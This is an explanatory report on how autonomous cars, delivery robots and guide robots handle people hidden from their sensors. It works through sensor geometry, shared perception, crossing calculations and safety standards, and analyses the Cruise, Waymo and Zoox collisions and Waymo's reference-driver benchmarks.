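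A pedestrian's feet may be visible beneath a parked car, but usually not to a sensor on a vehicle's roof. If the parked car is 5 m to the side, 1.8 m wide and 0.2 m off the ground, a lidar 2 m above the road can see only about half a metre of the ground under the car. To see the ground on the far side, the sensor would have to be lower than about 0.75 m, as it could be on a delivery robot or in a car's bumper. Wheels and kerbs can still hide the feet, especially when the sensor views a row of parked cars diagonally.

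A shadow can also reveal a hidden person. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a child 1.2 m tall casts a shadow about 2 m long, which might extend past the end of the van hiding the child. This works only in direct light from a suitable direction, and the van's own shadow may cover the child's.

### Sharing sensor data

Vehicles and roadside units can also share what their sensors detect, an approach called cooperative perception. A sender can transmit raw sensor data, a list of detected objects, or features, which are the intermediate results a neural network computes before it identifies objects. Raw data keeps the most detail but needs the most bandwidth. An object list needs little bandwidth, but the receiver can't use it to find a pedestrian the sender's detector missed.

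The receiver then has to match the sender's data to its own map. Both need accurate positions and headings, and clocks set to the same time, usually from satellite signals. A timing difference of 50 milliseconds misplaces a car travelling at 50 km/h by 0.7 m, and a heading error of one degree misplaces an object 40 m from the sender by the same amount. An error of that size can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a kerb or make one person appear on the map as two. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested shared perception on 32 driving routes, some with added delays and position errors, and found weaknesses in several key components.

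Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, measured what current radios can deliver. They drove three vehicles through junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, with a roadside lidar at one junction. Each vehicle and the roadside unit had a commercial radio for direct communication between road users. To align the data, they used centimetre-accurate satellite positioning, then adjusted the lidar scans until they fitted together.

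With unrestricted sharing, data from two more vehicles raised the average precision of one vehicle's lidar detector from 38 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. The next table shows how other methods performed when one vehicle received data from the other two and the roadside unit over the radios. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least 0.5.

| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | Score with unlimited network | Score with real radio limits |
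|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 75 | 50 |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

The lidars produced ten frames a second, so even CoSDH, which sends only selected features, fell nine frames behind. With one partner, it still needed 0.3 seconds. V2VNet did worse with three partners than with the roadside unit alone, because the extra data delayed every message. Even when Wu and colleagues sent so little data that capacity was no longer a problem, lost packets and delay still reduced accuracy.

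These results cover only cars, so they don't show how well sharing would reveal a child. The dataset's only roadside unit was at one junction, and *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) warns that single-junction data can make methods look better than they are, because the layout and traffic are always similar. Its own dataset covers three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 12 roadside lidars and 17 thermal cameras, which gives some idea of the equipment a city would need.

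Sharing also requires a sender with a view of the right place. If 5% of vehicles have compatible equipment and three other vehicles can see behind a van, the chance that at least one of them can report what is there is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

If half of all vehicles had vehicle-to-vehicle radios, the chance that at least one of three nearby vehicles had one would be about 88%, but a quiet street may have no other vehicles. The Obama administration proposed requiring these radios in new American cars, and the first Trump administration set the plan aside. Roadside units don't depend on other vehicles, but they cover only the places where somebody has paid for them.

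The messages may also be false, through a fault or an attack. A false report of a pedestrian causes needless braking and could lead to a rear-end collision, but a false report that an occupied space is empty could kill someone. A digital signature can show who sent a message, but not whether the sender's sensors were working. A cautious receiver would therefore brake for a single credible warning but require stronger evidence, such as agreement between independent senders, before treating hidden space as empty.

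### What can justify going faster

When a car moves sideways or creeps forward and its lidar then shows that a space is empty, this can count as an observation in the car's safety case. The car's clear distance has increased, so its sight-limited speed rises, subject to the sensor errors discussed earlier. Narksri's deadlock solution should carry less weight because it depends on what hidden drivers will do. A safety case that relies on it would need evidence of how often drivers fail to give way to a car edging out of a blind junction.

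Shared data can also count as an observation, but only if the sender reports where it looked and found nothing. An object list without a pedestrian might mean that nobody was behind a van or that the sender could not see there. A map that marks each cell as free, occupied or unknown distinguishes these two cases. For a 70 × 60 m area with half-metre cells, such a map takes only 4,200 bytes, which would fit into two of the data packets that Wu and colleagues sent.

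The receiver must also allow for the map's age, just as a planner does when it rules out positions from its own earlier views. A child running at 10 km/h covers 2.5 m in 0.9 seconds. If an empty patch 5 m across is surrounded by unknown space, a child could therefore have reached any part of it by the time a message delayed by 0.9 seconds arrives. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an area about 3.3 m across would still be certain to be empty.

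Braking drivers, radar echoes, feet and shadows can all justify slowing down. A developer might also let the car go faster when there are no such signs. In the earlier example, with 5 m of clear distance and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the risk of serious or fatal injury to someone who stepped out was 8% at 30 km/h and 25% at 40 km/h. Suppose a new radar detects 80% of hidden pedestrians early enough to avoid them, and the developer raises the speed to 40 km/h whenever it gives no warning. The risk is then 20% of 25%, or 5%, which looks like an improvement on the 8% at 30 km/h without the radar.

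But the 80% detection rate is an average over many streets. Where no surface reflects the radar into the gap, the car gets no warning, and the risk is the full 25%. The speed increase reduces the risk only where the radar detects more than 68% of hidden pedestrians, and the car cannot determine whether it is in such a place. The lack of a detection could justify a higher speed only if the radar could also confirm that its signal was reaching the gap, for example by detecting a known fixed object there. The radar would then be observing the space directly, and the car would still need a measured rate of missed pedestrians.

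## Deciding when to start moving

A delivery robot standing at the kerb is at almost no risk, but once it drives into the road, it may be unable to get clear of a vehicle it could not detect when it set off. The same choice between waiting and going arises for a guide robot leading a blind person, a warehouse truck at the end of an aisle, a robot arm after a stop, and a parked car with somebody beside it. Waiting usually only causes a delay, so a machine should need better evidence for going than for staying put.

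### Crossing a road with a limited view

Suppose a delivery robot wants to cross a one-way road 7 m wide at 1.5 m/s. It needs 7/1.5 = 4.7 seconds. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels

$$13.9 \times 4.7 \approx 65 \text{ m}$$

so the robot needs about 65 m of clear view before it sets off. If a parked van leaves it only 30 m, the crossing is safe only against traffic slower than 30/4.7 = 6.4 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

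These figures are optimistic because they treat the robot as a point that starts at full speed. For a robot of length $l$ that reacts after $t$ seconds and accelerates at $a$ to a speed $v$, the time to clear a road of width $w$ is

$$t + \frac{w + l}{v} + \frac{v}{2a}$$

A robot that is 0.7 m long, reacts in 0.5 seconds and accelerates at 1 m/s² takes 6.4 seconds to cross. It needs 89 m of clear view if traffic is moving at 50 km/h. With 30 m of clear view, it can cross safely only if traffic is slower than 17 km/h.

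Waiting for a longer gap costs little when the view is good. If cars arrive at random at an average rate of $q$ per second, the mean wait for a gap of $\tau$ seconds is

$$\frac{e^{q\tau} - 1}{q} - \tau$$

On a road with 600 cars an hour, the average wait is 2.4 seconds for a gap of 4.7 seconds and 5 seconds for a gap of 6.4 seconds. The realistic calculation, which requires the longer gap, therefore adds less than 3 seconds to the robot's average wait.

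Waiting helps when a bus or a group of pedestrians blocks the view, but a parked van will still hide the same stretch of road a minute later. The robot has to move to a better viewpoint, and the nearest is often the van's outer corner, where people on foot also stop to look. If the van takes up 2 m of the road's width, it shields the robot from approaching traffic up to that point. The remaining 5 m takes 3.3 seconds to cross, which reduces the necessary view to 46 m, and the robot can also see further from the corner. A traffic island halfway across would help even more, because the robot would cross only 3.5 m at a time. A 30 m view would then be enough for traffic at up to 46 km/h.

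A robot that sets off with 30 m of view depends on every approaching driver being alert enough to brake in time. With a guide robot, the safety of the person behind it depends on this too. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², a driver at 50 km/h stops in 28 m, just short of a robot that comes into view at 30 m. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 35 m and hits it. The robot may also be less than a metre tall and partly hidden by the same van.

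The calculation can also be correct and still lead to a collision if the list of vehicles is wrong. Suppose two cars are approaching at 50 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, and the software has merged their overlapping bounding boxes into one. The next vehicle on the robot's list is 90 m behind them. The robot waits for the first car to pass, calculates that 90 m is more than the 65 m it needs, and starts to cross. The second car reaches the robot 1.5 seconds later, when it is about 2 m into the road. A driver who reacts in one second would still hit the robot at about 35 km/h.

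The robot could avoid this error by checking the road instead of the list. Just after the first car passes, the uncounted car is in plain view about 21 m away. On a map of free, occupied and unknown space, the cells it covers are occupied whether or not the detector has counted it. A robot that sets off only when it has just observed 65 m of free road would wait. The rule also covers the van, because the road behind it is unknown, not free. If the detector counts one car twice, the robot only waits longer than necessary.

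### Vision-language models at the kerb

A different approach is to show a general-purpose model a picture of the crossing and ask whether it is safe to cross. Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Is it safe to cross?* with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and text. Their work was a step towards a robot guide for blind people. They drove a four-legged robot to street crossings and recorded the views ahead, to the left, to the right and of the ground. One researcher drove a car towards the crossing to create dangerous scenes. Three researchers then rated 55 images on a five-level scale from −2 (totally unsafe) to 2 (totally safe), and GPT-4V's task was to match their ratings.

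| Input to GPT-4V | Correct ratings out of 55 | Accuracy | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and rating criteria | 14 | 25% | 0.36 |
| With step-by-step instructions | 9 | 16% | 0.25 |
| With boxes drawn round objects | 18 | 33% | 0.12 |
| With object outlines filled in | 25 | 45% | 0.28 |
| With arrows showing motion | 25 | 45% | 0.43 |

The best accuracy was 45%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five levels. With only 55 images, that 45% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

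GPT-4V made both overcautious and dangerous errors. With step-by-step instructions, it tended to rate a scene as unsafe because a car was present, even when the car was far from the crossing. The filled outlines made it rate more scenes as unsafe, which raised its accuracy largely because most of the images were unsafe. The boxes sometimes covered the traffic signals. In two published examples, GPT-4V made the dangerous error of reporting that no car was approaching when one was, and corrected this once it received the motion arrows. Accuracy counts a needless wait and a step in front of a car as equal errors.

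Newer models would probably score much higher, but they would not fix a problem in the labels. The researchers recorded whether a vehicle was moving towards the crossing as "yes", "no" or "not visible", then applied rules that make no distinction between "no" and "not visible". A scene can therefore count as totally safe even when no camera shows whether a car is coming. This treats unknown space as free, and a model that reproduced every label perfectly would make the same error.

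Later work uses video instead of still images, which at least captures the motion that GPT-4V lacked. *WalkVLM* (2024) has models rate the danger to a blind person who walks straight ahead. *VIABench* (2026) uses videos from blind people and specifies when an instruction is due. In one example, the model has 2.4 seconds to tell the user that the crossing is about to end. Its crossing tasks include keeping the user within the crosswalk and guiding them onto the far pavement, which a model can do well without being able to judge a gap in traffic. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes PedVLM, which predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross. That helps a car decide whether to yield, but it doesn't help a robot at the kerb judge whether the road is clear.

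For a guide robot, the most important figure is how often "go" is wrong. If one "go" in 20 is wrong, someone who crosses ten roads a day gets a wrong one every two days on average. A test should report this rate separately and include scenes in which a van hides the road and the only correct answer is to wait or move to where the view is clear.

Until a model passes such a test, it is safer to let it veto a crossing than to let it start one. Guide dogs work this way. The handler listens to the traffic and gives the command, and the dog refuses if a vehicle is coming. Blind pedestrians rely mainly on hearing, according to Hwang and colleagues, and sound can reach them from behind a van that blocks every camera. A robot that can only veto adds its own check while keeping the person's listening as another. The robot also has to calculate the crossing from the person's walking speed. At 1 m/s,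 crossing 7 m takes 7 seconds and requires 97 m of clear view.

### Separation distances indoors

Factories have dealt with a similar problem for decades by keeping people far enough from a machine that it can stop before they reach it. The distance they need is called the protective separation distance. The trade magazine Motion and Mechatronics gives the formula in the current standard for placing safety sensors, ISO 13855:2024, as

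$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

$K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, and $T$ is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. $D_{DS}$ allows for how far somebody can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and $Z$ covers other allowances such as measurement error. $S$ must be at least 100 mm. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the machine stops 0.5 seconds after detection, and the two allowances are 0.85 m and 0.1 m, the sensor must detect the person at least 1.75 m from the hazard.

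When the machine moves too, the distance has to include its own travel. In speed and separation monitoring, a robot arm slows down as somebody approaches and stops before they can touch it. The method used to have a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. This is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot installations, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. Leaving out the allowances for reach and measurement error, the minimum distance is

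$$v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_m t_r + d_s$$

where $v_h$ and $v_m$ are the speeds of the human and the machine, $t_r$ is the reaction time, and $t_s$ and $d_s$ are the time and distance the machine needs to brake.

The same calculation works for driverless warehouse trucks, which are covered by ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023. Suppose a loaded truck moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It needs 1.9 m to stop, and a person walking towards it covers 2.6 m in that time, so the truck must detect them from at least 4.5 m away.

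At the end of an aisle, racking may hide the person until they are 1.5 m away, which is less than the distance the formula requires at 2 m/s. To reduce the required distance to 1.5 m, the truck would have to approach the corner at 0.64 m/s (2.3 km/h). If it stops at the corner, it should also pull away no faster than this until its scanner is past the racking. The alternative is to change the building, for example by cutting back the last section of racking or adding a scanner on the corner that covers both aisles.

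A robot arm in a fenced cell poses a harder problem because someone can be inside but out of view. Suppose a worker steps through the opening, the robot stops, and the worker walks behind a large fixture to clear a jam. The scanner at the opening no longer detects anyone, so if the robot restarts as soon as the scanner's field is clear, it will start with the worker still inside. ISO 10218-2, summarised in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, therefore covers restart interlocks, which hold the machine until somebody deliberately resets it, and protection against unexpected start-up.

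With an interlock, the person at the reset button decides when the robot can start, and that person may not be able to see behind the fixture either. Many factories therefore make each worker take a key or fit a padlock on the way in, and the robot cannot start until every key is back or every padlock is off. This works even if no sensor covers the fixture, because it tracks who has entered and left.

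Another way to protect hidden people is to make contact harmless. Power and force limiting, which ISO 10218-2 also covers, restricts how hard a robot arm can push or strike. An arm limited this way doesn't have to detect a person to avoid injuring them, although it is still dangerous if it holds a blade. The force of a moving car can't be limited enough to make contact harmless.

Robots on the pavement can use these methods, but the robot standards do not require them to. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) gives the scope of ISO 10218-1, which excludes service robots in places open to the public. Delivery and guide robots also cannot keep count of the people entering and leaving a street.

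### A pedestrian beneath a car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck her, stopped on top of her, and then drove off with her underneath. A filing by Cruise (2024) to a California regulator includes a technical investigation by the engineering firm Exponent. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car struck her.

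| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.8 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.2 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
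| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off |
| 3.8 s | Traction control responds as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent found that the car started moving because its software had misjudged where she was. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision system could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car's own body was blocking the view. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact.

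The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car to find a better one. According to Exponent, correcting either error would probably have kept the car where it was.

After a collision, the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so failure to recognise a human being did not cause the second movement. That treatment was appropriately cautious, but the software had the wrong location for the object.

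Other sensors did provide evidence of her position. A wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car could otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 m).

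Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was a hazard of the kind ISO 21448 covers. It also concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and parts of it are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume it shows the company in the best possible light. The findings about the second movement are believable partly because they are so damaging to Cruise.

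The Cruise car had stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. One of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. If the car had waited ten seconds for them, they could have kept it there. Koopman argues that a brief wait is justified after any detected collision, and that no vehicle should move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath.

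Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to its description of the defect quoted by NHTSA, a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", particularly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Before the recall, safety and engineering staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix could improve the detection of people under the car, according to The Autopian (2024), a car news site. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and the fleet kept running.

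### Checking the space around and under a parked car

A person or animal can get under a stopped car without being hit. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop. Two witnesses told the local news site Mission Local (2025) that he sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked under it. The car pulled away as he was heading for the pavement, and its right rear tyre ran over him.

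Waymo first said that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away. Mission Local (2025) described a video, released in December, that shows the cat under the car near the front right tyre for about 25 seconds before the car moved. A woman was crouching beside the car to coax him out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, and critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong. A driver might not have seen the cat, but would have had good reason to wait because a stranger was crouching at the door.

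Roof sensors are poorly placed to detect anything beside or under a parked car. Suppose a lidar is 2 m above the road on the centre line of a car 1.8 m wide, and the edge of the roof is 1.6 m high. The ray that grazes the edge drops 0.4 m for every 0.9 m it travels sideways. At 2.9 m from the car's side, the ray is still 0.3 m above the ground, about the height of a cat, so the lidar can't detect a cat closer than that. The short-range sensors that cover this strip usually point outwards and don't detect what is under the car.

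The sight-limited speed doesn't help either. If somebody is lying against a wheel, the clear distance is zero, so the safe speed is zero too. The car can't creep forward for a better view, because the first few centimetres of movement may injure the person.

It can, however, reason about the space beneath it much as a factory does with its padlocks. When a car drives forward into a parking place, its sensors observe the ground before the car covers it, so the software can establish that the space underneath starts out empty. The software can keep treating it as empty as long as sensors watch the whole edge of the car and detect nobody crossing it. If somebody small disappears next to the car, the software should mark the space beneath as possibly occupied until it detects them leaving. This applies the method of remembering empty places to the space hidden by the car itself. KitKat sat in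 front of the car before going under it, so a car with working front sensors could have had a record of him.

The method fails if the sensors switch off while the car is parked, or if one of them misses a single crossing. It also fails in a collision, when somebody crosses the edge too quickly to track. In those cases, a sensor under the floor or a person has to check directly.

The main drawback is false alarms from blowing leaves and plastic bags. If one departure in 50 leaves an object unaccounted for, and a remote operator takes 20 seconds to check the cameras, the average delay is 0.4 seconds per departure. Even if the operator often has to ask a passenger or passer-by to look, this adds little delay compared with slowing for every parked van. The operator does need a camera view that covers the blind strip, though, because otherwise the check would add nothing.

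### When standing still is the wrong choice

When a vehicle can't continue, it enters a state engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action might be safer.

Stopping halfway across a road is the clearest example. Suppose the delivery robot sets off when it can see 30 m along the road, and a car doing 50 km/h then appears at that distance, 2.2 seconds away. If the robot is at least 3.8 m across, it can reach the far side in time by carrying on, whereas stopping would leave it in the car's path. If it needs half a second to notice the car and reverse direction, it can get back to the kerb from up to 2.5 m out. Between 2.5 m and 3.8 m, it can't reach either side in time and depends on the driver to avoid it.

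A robot that can turn back therefore needs a shorter clear view before it starts. The worst position is 3.1 m out, where going on and going back both take 2.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 36 m in that time, so 36 m of clear view would always give the robot time to finish crossing or turn back, compared with 65 m if it can only go forward. The same logic applies in Zhang and Fisac's pursuit game, in which the car could wait to see what appeared before choosing how to respond.

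The saving depends on the robot detecting the car at once and the driver keeping straight. A driver who steers to pass behind the robot may hit it as it reverses. The pavement the robot left must also still be free, and a blind person can't safely walk backwards at short notice. A guide robot should therefore use the full forward calculation. The planner by Firoozi and colleagues bases its guarantee on always ending in a stop, so it would need a rule against stopping in a traffic lane before it could make this crossing.

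A car that stops in a live lane may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. Such crashes tend to be minor. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger looked at 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 14% of crashes in which the automated vehicle was stationary and about 25% of those in which it was moving at 1 to 10 mph (up to 16 km/h). The figures cover only crashes that happened, so they do not show how often a stop causes one. On a fast road at night, a stationary car could be in far more danger than these mostly urban reports suggest.

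Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced a design that made them clear the lane quickly. Pulling over is often the right choice after a breakdown, when the car has hit nobody. If the car stays in the lane after hitting something the software cannot locate, another vehicle might hit it from behind, but a person under the car may already be touching a wheel.

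Staying still can do harm even when somebody is trapped. The Cruise car came to rest with a tyre on the woman's leg, and a robot arm that stops while pinning somebody against a bench may go on pressing. But the machine's sensors may not show how the person is trapped, and so which direction would free them. In San Francisco, the emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it in place until they had freed the woman. People near a robot arm need a way to release its joints and push it back by hand.

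## When a collision with an emerging pedestrian counts as avoidable

The worst failure in the Cruise crash came after the car had hit someone. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped almost at once. The dispute over that crash is mainly about how the car was driving before she came into view.

When a company calls a collision with an emerging pedestrian unavoidable, it usually means that braking could not have prevented the collision once the pedestrian appeared. A regulator may also ask whether the car was already going too fast.

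### The collision on 24th Street

The best account so far is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary released on 3 March that draws on video from a school security camera and from the car. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, and it turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it, and crossed quickly behind the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported only minor injuries.

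The Waymo was passing the queue from front to back, so the Suburban was between the Waymo's sensors and the gap. The queue was on the Waymo's left and the impact was on its right, so the girl had already crossed most of the car's width. It was a clear, dry morning, so neither darkness nor weather contributed.

The first reports differed slightly from the NTSB's account, in which the SUV was waiting in a line of traffic. NHTSA's notice opening its defect investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), had her running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's account makes the scene look a little more ordinary, because a double-parked car outside a school suggests that somebody may be getting out. But NHTSA also listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and nothing in the NTSB's summary contradicts this. Parents also let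 children out of cars queuing outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

The speed limit where the girl was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, which the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. Police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

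Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have reached findings on the Santa Monica collision. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a 9 November Reuters report in The Straits Times about a separate inquiry, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no result.

### What Waymo claims

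Waymo gave its own account within days, in Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. Its argument has four steps:

1. The car was travelling at about 17 mph when the girl emerged.
2. It detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact.
3. A fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).
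4. The difference demonstrates the safety benefit of Waymo's system.

The NTSB confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking but gives no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's peer-reviewed model, but Waymo has not published its calculation for this collision, and its post gives no response times or braking rate. By the earlier formula for impact speed, braking distance at a given braking rate is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and impact speeds. This difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo and 17² − 14² = 93 for the human, so at the same braking rate the human would have braked over 37% of the Waymo's distance. At 7 m/s²,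 that is 1.3 m instead of 3.6 m. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's figure implies that the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later.

So Waymo claims that its car responded about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have, which is easy to believe. A person who responded half a second later than the car would have hit her at the full 17 mph. That person's car would also have arrived about 0.2 seconds earlier than Waymo's, but a child running at 10 km/h covers only 0.6 m in that time, so she would still have been in front of it.

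Lowering the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph reduces an average adult's risk of serious or fatal injury from about 9% to 3%, according to Monfort and Mueller's curve. Both figures are probably too low for a child.

The weak point is the phrase "in this same situation", which puts the human driver in the same place at the same 17 mph and so assumes that a good driver would have been going that fast.

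### When the model's clock starts

A reference driver model is a mathematical model of how a human driver would have responded, used as a benchmark for an automated system. Waymo's model here is apparently NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), since the words "peer-reviewed model" in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* link to a 2022 post about it. That post (Waymo, 2022) describes the model as the response time and evasive action of an ideal driver.

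Response time is hard to define on a real road because traffic often has no starting signal as clear as the light that tells a laboratory volunteer to press a pedal. Waymo's researchers measure it from the moment the driver first has surprising evidence of a conflict, such as a car in the next lane beginning to drift across the line. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes drivers as gradually accumulating such evidence until they act. The Robot Report notes that no single response time therefore applies to every scenario.

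According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the model fits response time as a linear function of "ramp-up time", which is roughly how long the evidence takes to build up:

$$t_{\text{response}} = c + m \, t_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The constants $c$ and $m$ come from data on human drivers who were watching the road. The modelled driver takes longer to respond to a car ahead that slows gently, which has a long ramp-up, than to a child who runs out from behind a large SUV, which has a short one. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by lowering $c$, which makes the modelled driver respond faster in every case.

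The modelled driver had no surprising evidence of the girl to respond to until she began to emerge, so the comparison starts at 17 mph. It can show which driver brakes better from that speed, but not whether the speed was right for a school at drop-off time.

Waymo's own paper *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies NIEON to reconstructed fatal crashes, recognises this limit. It distinguishes avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and examines only collision avoidance. Slowing down before reaching the Suburban would have counted as conflict avoidance.

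In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD). It runs without hand-coded rules or human annotation, so it could assess thousands of scenarios. ReD uses active inference, a theory in which drivers constantly imagine possible futures and act to reach the safest and most predictable one. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use and is working with the engineering body SAE towards an agreed way of using such models.

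A model of this kind could in principle slow down for a hidden child if the futures it considers include one. But Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for how "a careful and competent human driver responds to traffic conflicts" (quoted in *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*, 2026), so the test may still not cover a driver's speed before a conflict begins.

### Koopman's objection

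Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that Waymo chose the wrong comparison and that the car should have to match a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks apparent in the scene. He writes that a young child appearing from among stopped cars at school drop-off is not an exotic event. A careful driver would already have slowed down, so a fast reaction from 17 mph doesn't answer the criticism. He also objects to the word "suddenly" in Waymo's account, since it is unclear how else a pedestrian could appear from behind an SUV.

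Koopman relied on NHTSA's first description, which included the double-parked SUV, but his argument doesn't depend on that detail. The school, the time of day and the queue were evident before the girl came into view, and the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school.

His second example is a collision six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car, perhaps slightly injuring the hand of the car's driver. Zoox said the driver opened the door suddenly and that contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open. If a car has just parked on a busy shopping street, or if somebody is still sitting in it, a careful driver might slow down or move left within the lane. Zoox has not released video, so outsiders can't tell whether there was any such sign.

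The door is in some ways the easier case for Koopman. Moving over takes almost no time if the lane is wide enough, and the person inside a parked car may be visible through the window. In Santa Monica, the girl was hidden, and the obvious precaution was to slow down, which takes more time. Koopman told Axios that a careful driver might also have taken another route. This was only partly possible because the car had to deliver a passenger to the school, but it could have stopped further away or left by a different street.

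This criticism predates the collision. When Waymo first published its NIEON results, *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) called them "only half the story" because a safe vehicle must also avoid making its own mistakes.

### How much slower would have been enough

Neither Waymo nor the investigators have published the following calculation, but it uses only Waymo's two speeds. If the car had braked equally hard over the same distance from a lower speed, the difference between the squares would still have been 253. For the car to stop just short of the girl, the square of its starting speed must equal that figure:

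$$v = \sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} = \sqrt{253} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

A Waymo that had approached at about 16 mph instead of 17 would not have touched her.

This calculation assumes constant braking and an impact at exactly 6 mph. Waymo says "under 6", and an impact at 5 mph would raise the answer to 16.2 mph. The calculation also ignores the distance travelled before the brakes act, which is shorter at a lower speed, so including it would raise the answer slightly. It also assumes the car was in the same place when the girl emerged. A car that had slowed down earlier would have been further back, which would have helped here but might have been worse for some other child.

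The same method applies to a human driver. The next table assumes braking at 7 m/s² and response times of 0.3 seconds for the automated car and 0.6 seconds for the human. These values reproduce Waymo's figures of 6 and 14 mph.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, automated car | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops in time | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
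| 14 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The human would have had to approach at just under 13 mph to avoid her. If both response times were 0.2 seconds longer, the human's limit would be 13.5 mph, so the result doesn't depend much on the assumed times.

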